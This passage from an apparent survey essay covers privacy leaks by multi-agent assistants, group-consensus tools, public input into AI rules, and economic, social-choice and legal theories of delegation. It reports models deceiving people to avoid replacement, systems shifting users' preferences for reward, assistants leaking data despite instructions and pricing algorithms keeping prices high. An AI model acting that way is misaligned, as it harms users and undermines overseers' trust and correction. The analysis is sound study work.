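*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 562 synthetic workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. In a matched comparison, the model either answered the whole group or was told that only the person asking would see its reply. In both cases, a note identified who should not receive the sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 23% of group chats and 10% of private ones, and GPT-5.5 in 27% and 14%. Without the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information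 in 39% of the group chats and GPT-5.5 in 49%.

The strictest privacy instructions reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% to 9%, but the share of its answers that used the person's needs and preferences also fell from 82% to 66%. To find the cause of the leaks, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models separate questions about who was in the conversation, who already knew the secret and whether it was appropriate to share. The Llama models often lost track of the people, while the strongest models often leaked the information even when they answered all the questions correctly.

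A system shared by a whole team can also leak information. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 scenarios in which the system could complete the task without using any inappropriate information. They compared a single agent that saw everything with teams in which each agent held one person's information and exchanged messages with the others. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs.

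With a single agent, Claude Fable 5.1 shared 40.3% of the inappropriate facts and completed 83.3% of the tasks correctly. With one agent per person and no coordinator, it shared 11.4% and completed 71.1%. The share of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed correctly fell further, from 76.3% to 41.9%. Even in the best arrangement, agents shared an inappropriate fact, exposed something to the wrong person or missed a fact the task required in about 80% of runs.

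The models rarely leaked facts unrelated to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, passed on only 0.2% of these, compared with 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. It also passed on 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason for an absence. Giving the agents a memory helped them find what they needed, but it also exposed more information to people who should not have had access to it. Gupta and colleagues studied only cooperative users, so no one was trying to cause these leaks.

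### Helping a group agree

Some systems try to combine the preferences of a group's members. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) describes a recommender in which a language model picks the rule for doing this, judging the options by fairness, satisfaction and consensus. The model chose an additive rule in 6 of 16 cases. People gave its recommendations the highest average fairness rating of any method, 0.82 on a scale from −3 to 3. But the overall differences between methods could have been due to chance (p = 0.068), and the method people found fairest depended on the make-up of the group. The study provides little evidence that a model can choose a rule better than a designer who picks one in advance.

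Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a group can endorse. It works in stages:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one.
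4. The members criticise the selected statement, the system drafts and selects revisions in the same way, and the members choose between the results.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published experiments in 2024 with more than 5,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The researchers found a similar increase in agreement when they repeated the exercise with a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

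This is good evidence that the machine writes statements people like, but weaker evidence that the groups reached better conclusions. The machine doesn't check facts, and a statement can gain support by being vague about whatever divides the group. The participants also never talked to each other directly, so they missed whatever people learn from arguing with each other.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) cites evidence that AI facilitators may not reliably improve a group's performance, and that users' satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well they reasoned. Many earlier comparisons of AI and human facilitators looked at single remarks or tightly controlled turns, so this study has people discuss live how to divide money between charities. It measures how their allocations change and what they think of the process.

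A single statement may not represent a divided group. *Generative social choice*, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces several statements and assigns each to an equal share of the people. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for the statement whose twentieth most enthusiastic supporter likes it as much as possible, assigns it to its 20 most enthusiastic supporters, and repeats with the remaining 80 people. If 40 people share one view and 60 another, about two of the five statements should reflect the first view, much as the pizza lovers got four of the ten lunches.

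Fish and colleagues prove that this method represents large, like-minded groups fairly if the language model can always find the best statement and predict how much each person would agree with it. Real models do both imperfectly. In a trial, the researchers used the method to summarise Americans' views on how far chatbots should personalise their answers, and most people in a second sample felt well represented by one of the five statements. But someone still has to decide what the chatbot will do if, for example, two statements call for more personalisation and three for less.

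### Asking the public to help write the rules

Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on proposed rules for an AI system and could add their own. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. It identifies statements with support across the groups, as the bridging score in Community Notes does.

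Anthropic's researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, combined similar ones and turned those with broad support into a list of principles. About half of the list overlapped with the company's principles. The researchers then trained two small models, one on the public's list and one on the company's. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution, on respect for the rights of disabled people. The public supplied and voted on the ideas, but Anthropic controlled the editing, the training and the decision about what to use in its products.

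OpenAI's *collective alignment* exercise in 2025 compared people's preferences with the company's existing rules, the Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI drafted changes where their preferences differed from the Model Spec, and adopted some but not all of them. According to OpenAI, the September 2025 update included several improvements based on this input, along with clearer wording in the sections on staying within bounds and on seeking the truth with users.

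In both exercises, how views were combined affected what the public could change. Polis favors rules that different groups agree on, so one that matters greatly to a small minority may be dropped. Comparing people's preferences with an existing document makes particular disagreements easy to find and correct, but participants are less likely to question the order of authority. Neither company let participants vote on the final text or overrule its decision. Whether such exercises still make the rules legitimate is a question for the later section on social theory.

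## Changes needed in economic theory

Economists have long studied delegation, bargaining and welfare, so their theories may help with AI decision-making. But four standard assumptions fit AI assistants badly: that people have fixed tastes before they choose, that their choices reveal what is good for them, that an agent knows its task but has interests of its own, and that prices combine what everyone wants.

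### Tastes that a system can change

Suppose an app shows Ruth either essays or short clips on each of two days, and she rates what she sees. At first she rates essays 6 and clips 4. If she gets clips on the first day, her tastes change, and on the second day she rates clips 9 and essays 2. If she gets essays, her tastes stay the same.

| Shown on both days | Ratings she gives at the time | Total by her original tastes | Total by her changed tastes |
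|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Clips | 4 + 9 = 13 | 8 | 18 |

An app that maximises Ruth's ratings shows her clips. Her measured satisfaction rises by 1 point, but by her original tastes she is 4 points worse off. Counting the change as a gain also requires treating a 9 from the new Ruth as worth more than a 6 from the old one, which is much like comparing two people's utilities.

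If the "clips" were string quartets, which she learned to love after a dull first evening, many people would set aside her original tastes and say the app had done her a favour, even though the numbers would be the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a model in which a system's actions can change the user's reward function. In its main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure loses 100 points by his tastes at the time, and each later one gains 100. Over two steps the system breaks even, and over three or more it gains by changing him.

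They also prove a more general result for a person whose tastes can change only once. If a system can achieve a higher long-run average rating after the change than it could without it, the system will always cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. How easily real products can shift people's tastes is a separate empirical question. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it gives the system more reason to show clickbait, which pleases people today and loses their trust later.

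Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. A system that serves only a person's original tastes can trap them in those tastes. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. A more cautious objective allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of tastes the person could come to have. If Ruth would have read essays anyway, this objective rules out both the clips and the quartets.

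*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, Ruth's chance of choosing clips over essays rises from 12% to 99.9%, a change that would exceed any sensible limit. But the baseline is hard to choose. If every other app she might use shows clips, her tastes would have changed anyway, and this app can show clips too without exceeding the limit.

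*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) instead drops satisfaction as the measure of welfare and gives weight to commitments that people hold with good information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. This would help to separate the quartets from the conspiracy theories. But a persuasive system could also produce the endorsement, so someone would have to check how the person came to give it.

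### Whether choices reveal welfare

The smart pantry harmed its owner because what he ate did not show what he wanted. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid this inversion problem by defining welfare through choices alone, without asking what lies behind them. They describe a choice situation by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect the choice but should not affect how an outsider evaluates the options. Examples are the order of a menu or the time at which someone decides. Their welfare relation, written P*, is:

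x P* y if, in every situation that counts, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the pantry's owner prefers Doritos to an apple when the bag is open, prefers the apple when the bag is shut, and always likes stale bread least. Then P* ranks the apple and the Doritos above the bread but doesn't rank them against each other.

P* can't contain a cycle, however inconsistent a person's choices are. Suppose a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. A person offered all three has to choose something, but can't choose b because a is available, and for the same reason can't choose c or a. The same argument rules out cycles of any length, provided that the person would choose something from every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, in situations that count for judging welfare, P* never ranks a chosen option below another option in the same set. Every other relation with this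 property is less informative.

P* does not rank options when a person's choices between them conflict, which is often when the person most needs help. Applying it also requires knowing what someone would choose under all the relevant conditions, and an AI system may control those conditions. If the pantry always leaves a bag of Doritos open, Doritos will look unambiguously better than apples in its records.

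Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, if the analysts justify the exclusion. The economist Robert Sugden objects to how this works in practice. In an experiment by Bernheim and others, people valued the same investment described in two ways, for example as earning 7% a year for ten years and as turning $100 into $197. Some people who did not understand compound interest gave different values for the two descriptions, and the researchers treated the value given for the second description as correct.

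Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is the correct one. He argues that economists can call one answer a mistake only by imagining an "inner rational agent" who would have reasoned consistently, and that psychology gives no reason to think people contain one. Bernheim answers that he excludes only errors of fact or logic. That defence is convincing when the error is specific. Sugden himself accepts that someone may have chosen badly if she picks a box of pears because she thinks it holds bananas, when she would rather have had the apples in the other box. The defence is less convincing when the person had no settled value for the investment to begin with.

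Sugden would replace preference satisfaction with *opportunity*. He argues that having more options is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. A 30-year-old can sensibly want a larger pension without knowing what she will spend it on at 80. By this standard, an assistant that finds Ruth three more flats she can afford has helped her, even if she ranks flats differently every day.

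The opportunity criterion avoids inferring a utility function, but it gives an assistant little guidance on which flat to show first. It also doesn't suit the pantry's owner, who wants fewer options, and Sugden concedes that he says relatively little in his book about people who admit to such problems. It would not detect the change in Ruth's tastes either, since the app could keep the essays one tap away throughout. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

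### An agent that shares the goal but doesn't know it

In economics, a *principal–agent problem* arises when someone delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and private information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate it with a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. The owner takes in $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises the chance of gold from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage of zero, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile to him, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

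The robot in an assistance game already shares the human's goal but doesn't know what it is, so a bonus would not improve its behaviour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, divide the design of an AI agent into finding out what the principal wants and ensuring that the agent honours it. The usual economic theory covers only the second part, because it takes the preferences as known. They expect the first part to be easier for someone selling a house, who cares mainly about price and speed, than for a buyer, who also cares about schools, noise, the commute and much else.

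Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, connect the two problems through the theory of contracts. A *complete contract* would specify what the agent gets for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider mistakes in them routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify a reward for each.

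Economists have shown that when an agent has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, weakening the reward for the measurable task can be better. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative teaching. Similarly, designers of a driverless car may need to reward speed less than they could, because they can't reliably reward letting other drivers in.

The analogy with workers fails partly because workers have their own interests, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal. In principle, then, there is no conflict of interest for pay to resolve. In practice, a conflict arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then earns a high reward at their expense.

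The other difference is in how gaps in a contract or reward function are filled. Suppose a worker paid for each box she carries across a room finds a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose money, her job or her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems draw on norms from outside their reward functions. They don't mean a fixed list of norms, because the right action changes if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and may change again if the vase is sacred. Language models trained on human writing would now probably recognise most of this. The remaining problem is to make them act on it when the reward favours doing something else.

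Rauba and colleagues argue that the older theory applies after all if AI agents develop goals that conflict with their users'. They cite experiments in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and recommend economists' usual remedies, such as monitoring, screening and incentives. Monitoring and screening carry over to AI agents fairly easily. Incentives are harder to apply, because the miner's bonus works only if he wants money. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers typically train AI agents for narrow goals, and ask what could serve the role of money among them.

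### Markets in which AI agents bargain

Two theorems explain why economists trust prices to combine people's wants. According to the first, if markets are perfectly competitive and cover everything people care about, trade leads to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the market gives more weight to people who start with more wealth. In the earlier payment scheme, 23 °C beat 19 °C by £16 to £12, and £10 of the £16 came from Ruth. If she were poorer and could offer only £5, 23 °C would lose by £12 to £11, even though the cold would make her just as uncomfortable as if she were richer.

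By the second welfare theorem, a society can reach any efficient distribution by first reallocating what people own and then letting them trade. In theory, this answers the objection about wealth, but someone has to choose the distribution. Some things people value, such as fair treatment, also can't be fully traded.

AI agents could bring real markets closer to the theory by making it easier to search, haggle and write contracts. Many trades that would benefit both sides don't happen because arranging them takes too long. The assistants of Ruth, Omar and Lena could agree on a small payment for the thermostat setting every morning, which no one would bother to do in person. Easier bargaining wouldn't make Ruth any richer, however, so her wants would still count for less. Shahidi and colleagues expect efficiency gains but also congestion and obscure pricing, and consider the net effect on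 welfare an open empirical question.

Assistants also make mistakes about what their users want. Suppose a million assistants each misjudge the value of a carton of oat milk by about 50p. If their errors are independent and not biased in either direction, the average error is only about 0.05p, and the price still reflects what people want. If they all use a model that overrates oat milk by 10p, the average error is 10p however many assistants there are. Hadfield and Koh conclude that shared errors or manipulation could stop prices from reflecting preferences. They also describe a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices leave consumers better off, because the distortion lowers prices by more than enough to make up for the mistakes.

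Matching people with each other may be harder for an AI than buying milk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, even slightly inaccurate stand-ins that can search an unlimited pool do worse than a person who meets just two candidates.

Bargaining creates another risk, because people can choose how stubborn their assistants are. Suppose Ruth is selling Omar a bicycle, and the sale creates a gain of £100 for them to share. If she tells her assistant to refuse any share below £70, Omar's assistant does better to accept £30 than to walk away. If Omar gives the same instruction, the two assistants demand £140 of a £100 gain, and there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh say this kind of race to the bottom is possible, but they don't predict it. The evidence that pricing algorithms can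 keep prices high is firmer. Independent algorithms have learned to do so in simulated markets, and Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations after 2017.

### Good preference estimates and central planning

If AI systems could estimate everyone's preferences accurately, a central planner might not need prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that nobody could collect the information. Much of it, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, is local, short-lived or hard to put into words.

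Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn this into a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Whoever owns the cafés has more bargaining power, and so more reason to invest effort in them. Two numbers matter. Joint direction by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value, before multiplication, that she could produce alone with her own café. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

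λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

This assumes that headquarters can use the cafés without the manager's private knowledge. If only she knows the local customers and suppliers, headquarters gains nothing by owning her café, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership is better. They argue that AI can let headquarters use a business without such private knowledge by recording what only people on the spot used to know. Walmart, for example, can use its systems to learn from sales data what a shopkeeper once learned from customers.

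Both results are proved within a model, but the claim that AI will capture most local knowledge is a forecast. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with more centralisation, but existing studies of industrial concentration don't cover the highly capable AI they have in mind. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that the framework rightly draws attention to that possibility.

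Even if the forecast is right, the model is about who should own a firm's assets, which is only part of running an economy. A planner that knew exactly how much everyone likes strawberries would still need to know that a grower's pump failed this morning, and the grower would need a reason to report the failure and fix it. Sensors might report the failure, but a market also gives the grower a reason to fix the pump, because the grower loses money until it works.

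Some followers of Hayek have a deeper objection. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* distinguishes knowledge from information and treats market outcomes as the result of people choosing and acting. On this view, some preferences don't exist until people face a real choice at a real price, so a planner can't collect them in advance. A planner that decided what people could try would also shape the tastes it was estimating, as the app did when it led Ruth to like clips.

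Good estimates would therefore address only part of Hayek's argument. Even with them, the planner would also have to decide how much weight to give one person's gain against another's loss. A market weights people by wealth, without anyone having to choose the weights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrating economic power can also concentrate political power, so the people to whom a planner gave the smallest weights might find it hard to change them.

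## Changes needed in social theory

A planner that gives each person a weight must first decide who gets one. Social choice theory usually starts from a fixed list of members, such as the citizens of a country. The users of an AI system are rarely such a fixed group, and what it does for them also affects people who never use it. AI also challenges the assumption in democracy that finding out what people want goes together with letting them decide. Voting does both, so the two have rarely been separated, but a system that could predict votes would show what people want without letting them decide.

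### Who counts

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says that designers who want a system to follow society's views must decide three things beforehand: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). They can't put standing to a vote, for example, without first deciding who may vote on it, as when men in the United States voted to let women vote.

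The simplest rule counts only current users. Suppose a driverless car learns from its passenger how fast to drive. Driving fast gives her 3 units of utility, but the noise and dirty air reduce the utility of 100 people along the road by 0.05 units each. The car should drive fast if only the passenger counts, but slow down if everyone counts, because the others' total loss of 5 units exceeds her gain of 3.

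Some groups are less able to object than the people along the road. Children are harder to consult, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Their parents often speak for them, but the young and the old differ on some questions, such as acceptance of gay and transgender people. Future people can't say anything, and the living tend to care less about them than about themselves. Animals depend on whoever is in charge of them. Baum warns that factory-farm robots that learned only from the managers could treat livestock worse than human workers do.

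A defender of the rule could reply that children, animals and future people count indirectly because users care about them. But then a cow gets only as much protection as users' sympathy provides. The reply also relies on what the Stanford chapter calls nosy preferences. A system that ignored these to protect people's private choices would also ignore sympathy for cows, so it could protect cows only by giving them standing of their own.

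Counting everyone has its own problems. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, and a simple sum might let their interests decide everything. If AI systems had standing, someone could win every vote by making enough copies of one. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, points out that people could also change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. It helps to separate having a vote from having one's interests count. Designers can make a car take account of a pedestrian's lungs without asking her opinion. Someone has to estimate the interests of cows and future people, and the designers have to choose who does.

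Measurement involves ethical choices too. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss of one unit in 50 years counts as about 22 units today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing.

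Aggregating people's views is difficult when they hold values they refuse to trade off against others. One person may hold that heavy pollution is never acceptable, and another that nobody may tell a driver how to drive. A system that adds up views has to cap the strength of both views, which misrepresents both people. Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to society. He is right, but some choices are easier to defend than others, and ignoring everyone outside the car is hard to defend.

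### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the system's aim. A driverless car would aim to follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting people other than its user. They argue for this change from several premises, and someone who thinks preferences are what matters has an answer to each.

An informed preference already takes a person's values and reasons into account, so satisfying it serves those values too. If Ruth wants a warmer room because she values her health, warming the room also serves that value. This is a reply to the argument that preferences are only evidence of what matters because people construct them from values and reasons.

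Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that training data mostly don't record the right kind of preferences. Labellers judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they want all things considered. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers wouldn't show that the model should do it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A preference theorist would say that the survey question was the wrong one and that the survey left out the copyright holders, who stand to lose.

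Another premise, which Berlin held, is that some values have no common measure. That may be true, but norms also involve trade-offs between values. A speed limit balances travel time against injuries, even if nobody states how much extra travel time is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

The remaining premise is practical. Working out how to satisfy everyone's preferences is computationally intractable, developers have little incentive to build an impartial system, and such a system would concentrate enormous power. A preference theorist can accept all this and still judge norms by how well they satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard people use to judge it.

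This last reply seems sound, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the practical proposal, since both sides would build a car that follows the rules of the road. They would still disagree about a norm that most people accept but serves them badly. The preference theorist would replace it with whatever satisfies preferences better, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want the people affected to renegotiate it.

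### Fair claims and possible agreements

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than the true moral principles. In *Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) apply this idea to four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. An assistant that keeps its user hooked to raise revenue favours the developer over the user. One that helps a user dominate other people favours the user over society, and one that restricts users too much in the name of national security favours society over the user.

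Judging what is disproportionate requires knowing each party's *claims*, meaning what others owe them. Gabriel and Keeling think the principles that determine these claims should come from a fair process of public deliberation. Some claims, such as privacy, are rights, which they say a system should respect rather than weigh. In *A Matter of Principle?* they object that the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" offers too little guidance when several parties are involved, and doesn't justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects.

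*Contractualists* ask what people could agree to. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns this into a formal procedure for machines such as household robots. An objection must concern the interests of someone affected, belong to one individual rather than combine several people's objections, and be available to anyone in a similar position. The procedure then compares objections in pairs, so the number of people on each side makes no difference.

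Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from bargaining instead. They suggest maximising Nash welfare, the product of each person's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Since this takes a lot of computation, the system would follow ordinary rules in routine cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or high-stakes ones.

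A dispute over noise shows how these approaches differ. Suppose an assistant manages the courtyard of a block of flats. Forty neighbours want music until 1 a.m. on Fridays, but a nurse has to get up at five the next morning. The table gives each person's gain or loss compared with a quiet night.

| Option | Each of the 40 neighbours | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet from 11 p.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
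| Music until 1 a.m. | 2 | −30 | 50 |
| Music, and the neighbours pay for her hotel | 1.5 | 1 | 61 |

If there is a hotel nearby and the nurse is happy to go, the third option has the highest total and leaves everyone better off than a quiet night. The approaches come apart when there is no hotel:

- A preference sum allows the music, because the neighbours gain 80 and the nurse loses 30.
- Scanlon's test requires quiet. The nurse loses 30 if there is music, no neighbour loses more than 2 without it, and anyone who worked early shifts could make the same objection.
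- Bargaining gives quiet if the courtyard is quiet until people agree otherwise, since the nurse would refuse. If the music plays until they agree otherwise, she has to offer the neighbours something to stop it.
- Gabriel and Keeling's account depends on facts that aren't in the table. The assistant needs to know what principle a fair process has produced, and whether it includes a right to sleep. If it does, a vote of 40 to 1 doesn't override it.

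Scanlon's test looks best here, but it can go wrong when many people have almost as much at stake. If the neighbours were musicians who would each lose 29 without the courtyard, the test would still favour the nurse, although they would lose 1,160 between them. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, following the philosopher John Broome, proposes giving each claim influence in proportion to its strength instead. In the original dispute, the nurse's claim is 30 and the neighbours' claims total 80, so a weighted lottery would give her quiet on about 27% of Fridays.

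Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, following the usual rule prevented something that would have benefited everyone. Models told to follow rules did badly on those cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all of them right but wrote the longest answers. However, the researchers chose the right answers themselves, based on the agreement they thought a negotiation would reach. The test therefore shows that models can apply the theory, but not whether real neighbours would agree. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest basing the approach on impartial deliberation, which might help the nurse when the music is already playing.

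*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about what people choose when they have to be impartial. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI system. Those who didn't know their own position in the group chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who did. Concern about fairness, not attitudes to risk, explained this difference. Harsanyi, by contrast, expected an impartial person to maximise average utility.

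### Wanting less because one has less

All of these approaches can go wrong if people have learned to expect too little. A preference is *adaptive* when someone has come to want less because she has little. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Suppose Lena keeps her flat at 19 °C after years of being unable to afford more heat. She may like the cold, or she may have got used to it and be happier at 22 °C. If she would ask for 19 °C either way, her request is not evidence for one explanation over the other, and a system that gave each a 50% probability before she asked should still do so afterwards.

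The system could learn more by offering her two weeks of free heating at any setting. Suppose there is a 60% chance she would turn the heat up if she had adapted, and a 10% chance if she likes the cold. If she turns it up, the probability that she had adapted rises to 86%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 31%, because she might keep the heat low out of habit even if she had adapted. The trial could also give her a taste for warmth that she can't afford afterwards, so the system should tell her what happens when it ends.

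None of this justifies having the system turn up the heating for her. Gabriel and Keeling argue that an assistant should benefit its user when she asks and in the way she expects. Some people live simply because they believe in it, and a person who is content with a disability may understand her life better than a designer who assumes she has just adapted to it.

It matters more when Lena's requests affect what others get. A controller that shares out heat in proportion to requests, like the first one in the Stockholm simulation, would give her less because she had gone without before. A fairer controller would reserve a normal share for her and let her decline it. This fits an approach based on claims better than one that sums preferences, because others may owe Lena just as much even when she hopes for less.

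### Good decisions and legitimate ones

A decision is good if it serves the people it affects, and *legitimate* if it is made by someone entitled to make it, through a procedure that people have reason to accept even when they lose. If a stranger broke into the office and set the ideal temperature, the decision would be good but not legitimate, while a fair vote could legitimately choose a worse temperature.

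Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that people accept controversial decisions from unelected officials, such as those in public health, when the officials are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that people can challenge. They would hold AI systems to the same conditions. According to MINT, their research group, they find that RLHF, crowdsourcing and written constitutions all lack legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

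By this standard, the public-input exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI gave the companies better information, but not the right to decide for everyone. Publishing the rules, with reasons, helps people challenge them. But the participants couldn't overrule the companies, so any democratic oversight would have to come from outside, such as from a legislature.

If a system could predict exactly how everyone would vote, the argument for using its predictions would be that they give the same result without the effort of holding a vote. People could also have a say in thousands of small decisions that nobody has time to vote on. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour would welcome a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban helps no one. Doctors already act on what an unconscious patient would probably want.

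Doctors act on a prediction of what an unconscious patient would want because they can't ask her. If she is awake, even a perfect prediction that she would agree to an operation doesn't give the surgeon permission to begin. She has to give consent herself, and she can withhold it for reasons she thinks of at the last moment. Similarly, predicting a vote can't replace holding one, because voting lets people decide together and remove those in charge. A campaign can also change minds, so a prediction made before the debate may differ from the vote after it, and using the prediction instead would prevent the debate.

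In practice the prediction would also contain errors. Suppose 51% of people would vote yes, and the system wrongly predicts that one in twenty of these yes voters would vote no. It is right about more than 97% of all voters, but it predicts that yes will lose with 48.5% of the vote. Nobody would discover the error without real votes to compare with the prediction. The system could also influence the opinions it predicts. Spizzirri warns that an assistant could build so much trust that its users agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

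These objections are weaker when the decision is small and reversible and people have agreed to let the system predict. The residents could vote to let the assistant grant exceptions to the noise rule, as long as any of them can object in time and a later vote can withdraw the power. Using predictions to choose a government, or to decide whether to keep the assistant, would be much harder to justify. Predictions have a smaller role in the Habermas Machine, since the group's members still make the final choice. Future people and animals can't vote, so a prediction doesn't replace their vote, and it may be the best evidence their human representatives can get.

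## Changes needed in law

Brokers, lawyers and trustees make decisions for other people, and courts have long decided what they owe the people they serve. These rules depend on the decision-maker being a person who can agree to take on the job and can be made to pay for doing it badly. An AI system can't be fined or sued in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how far the rules apply to it.

### What a human agent owes

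In law, an *agent* is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow. The main rules concern authority, loyalty, care and disclosure.

An agent has authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the task requires. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces the US test, which depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes in context. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent who has to send a document overnight for at most $100. He can choose the carrier, but if he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

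Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a payment from the other side or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else, unless the principal consents after learning the relevant facts. He must also work with the care and competence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. He has a reason to disclose whom he is acting for, because if he hides it and the buyer doesn't pay, the seller can sue him.

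These rules let people delegate without listing everything they want. Designers of AI agents also have to deal with incomplete instructions. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. Nobody had set a maximum price, but a careful human shopper would probably have asked before buying them.

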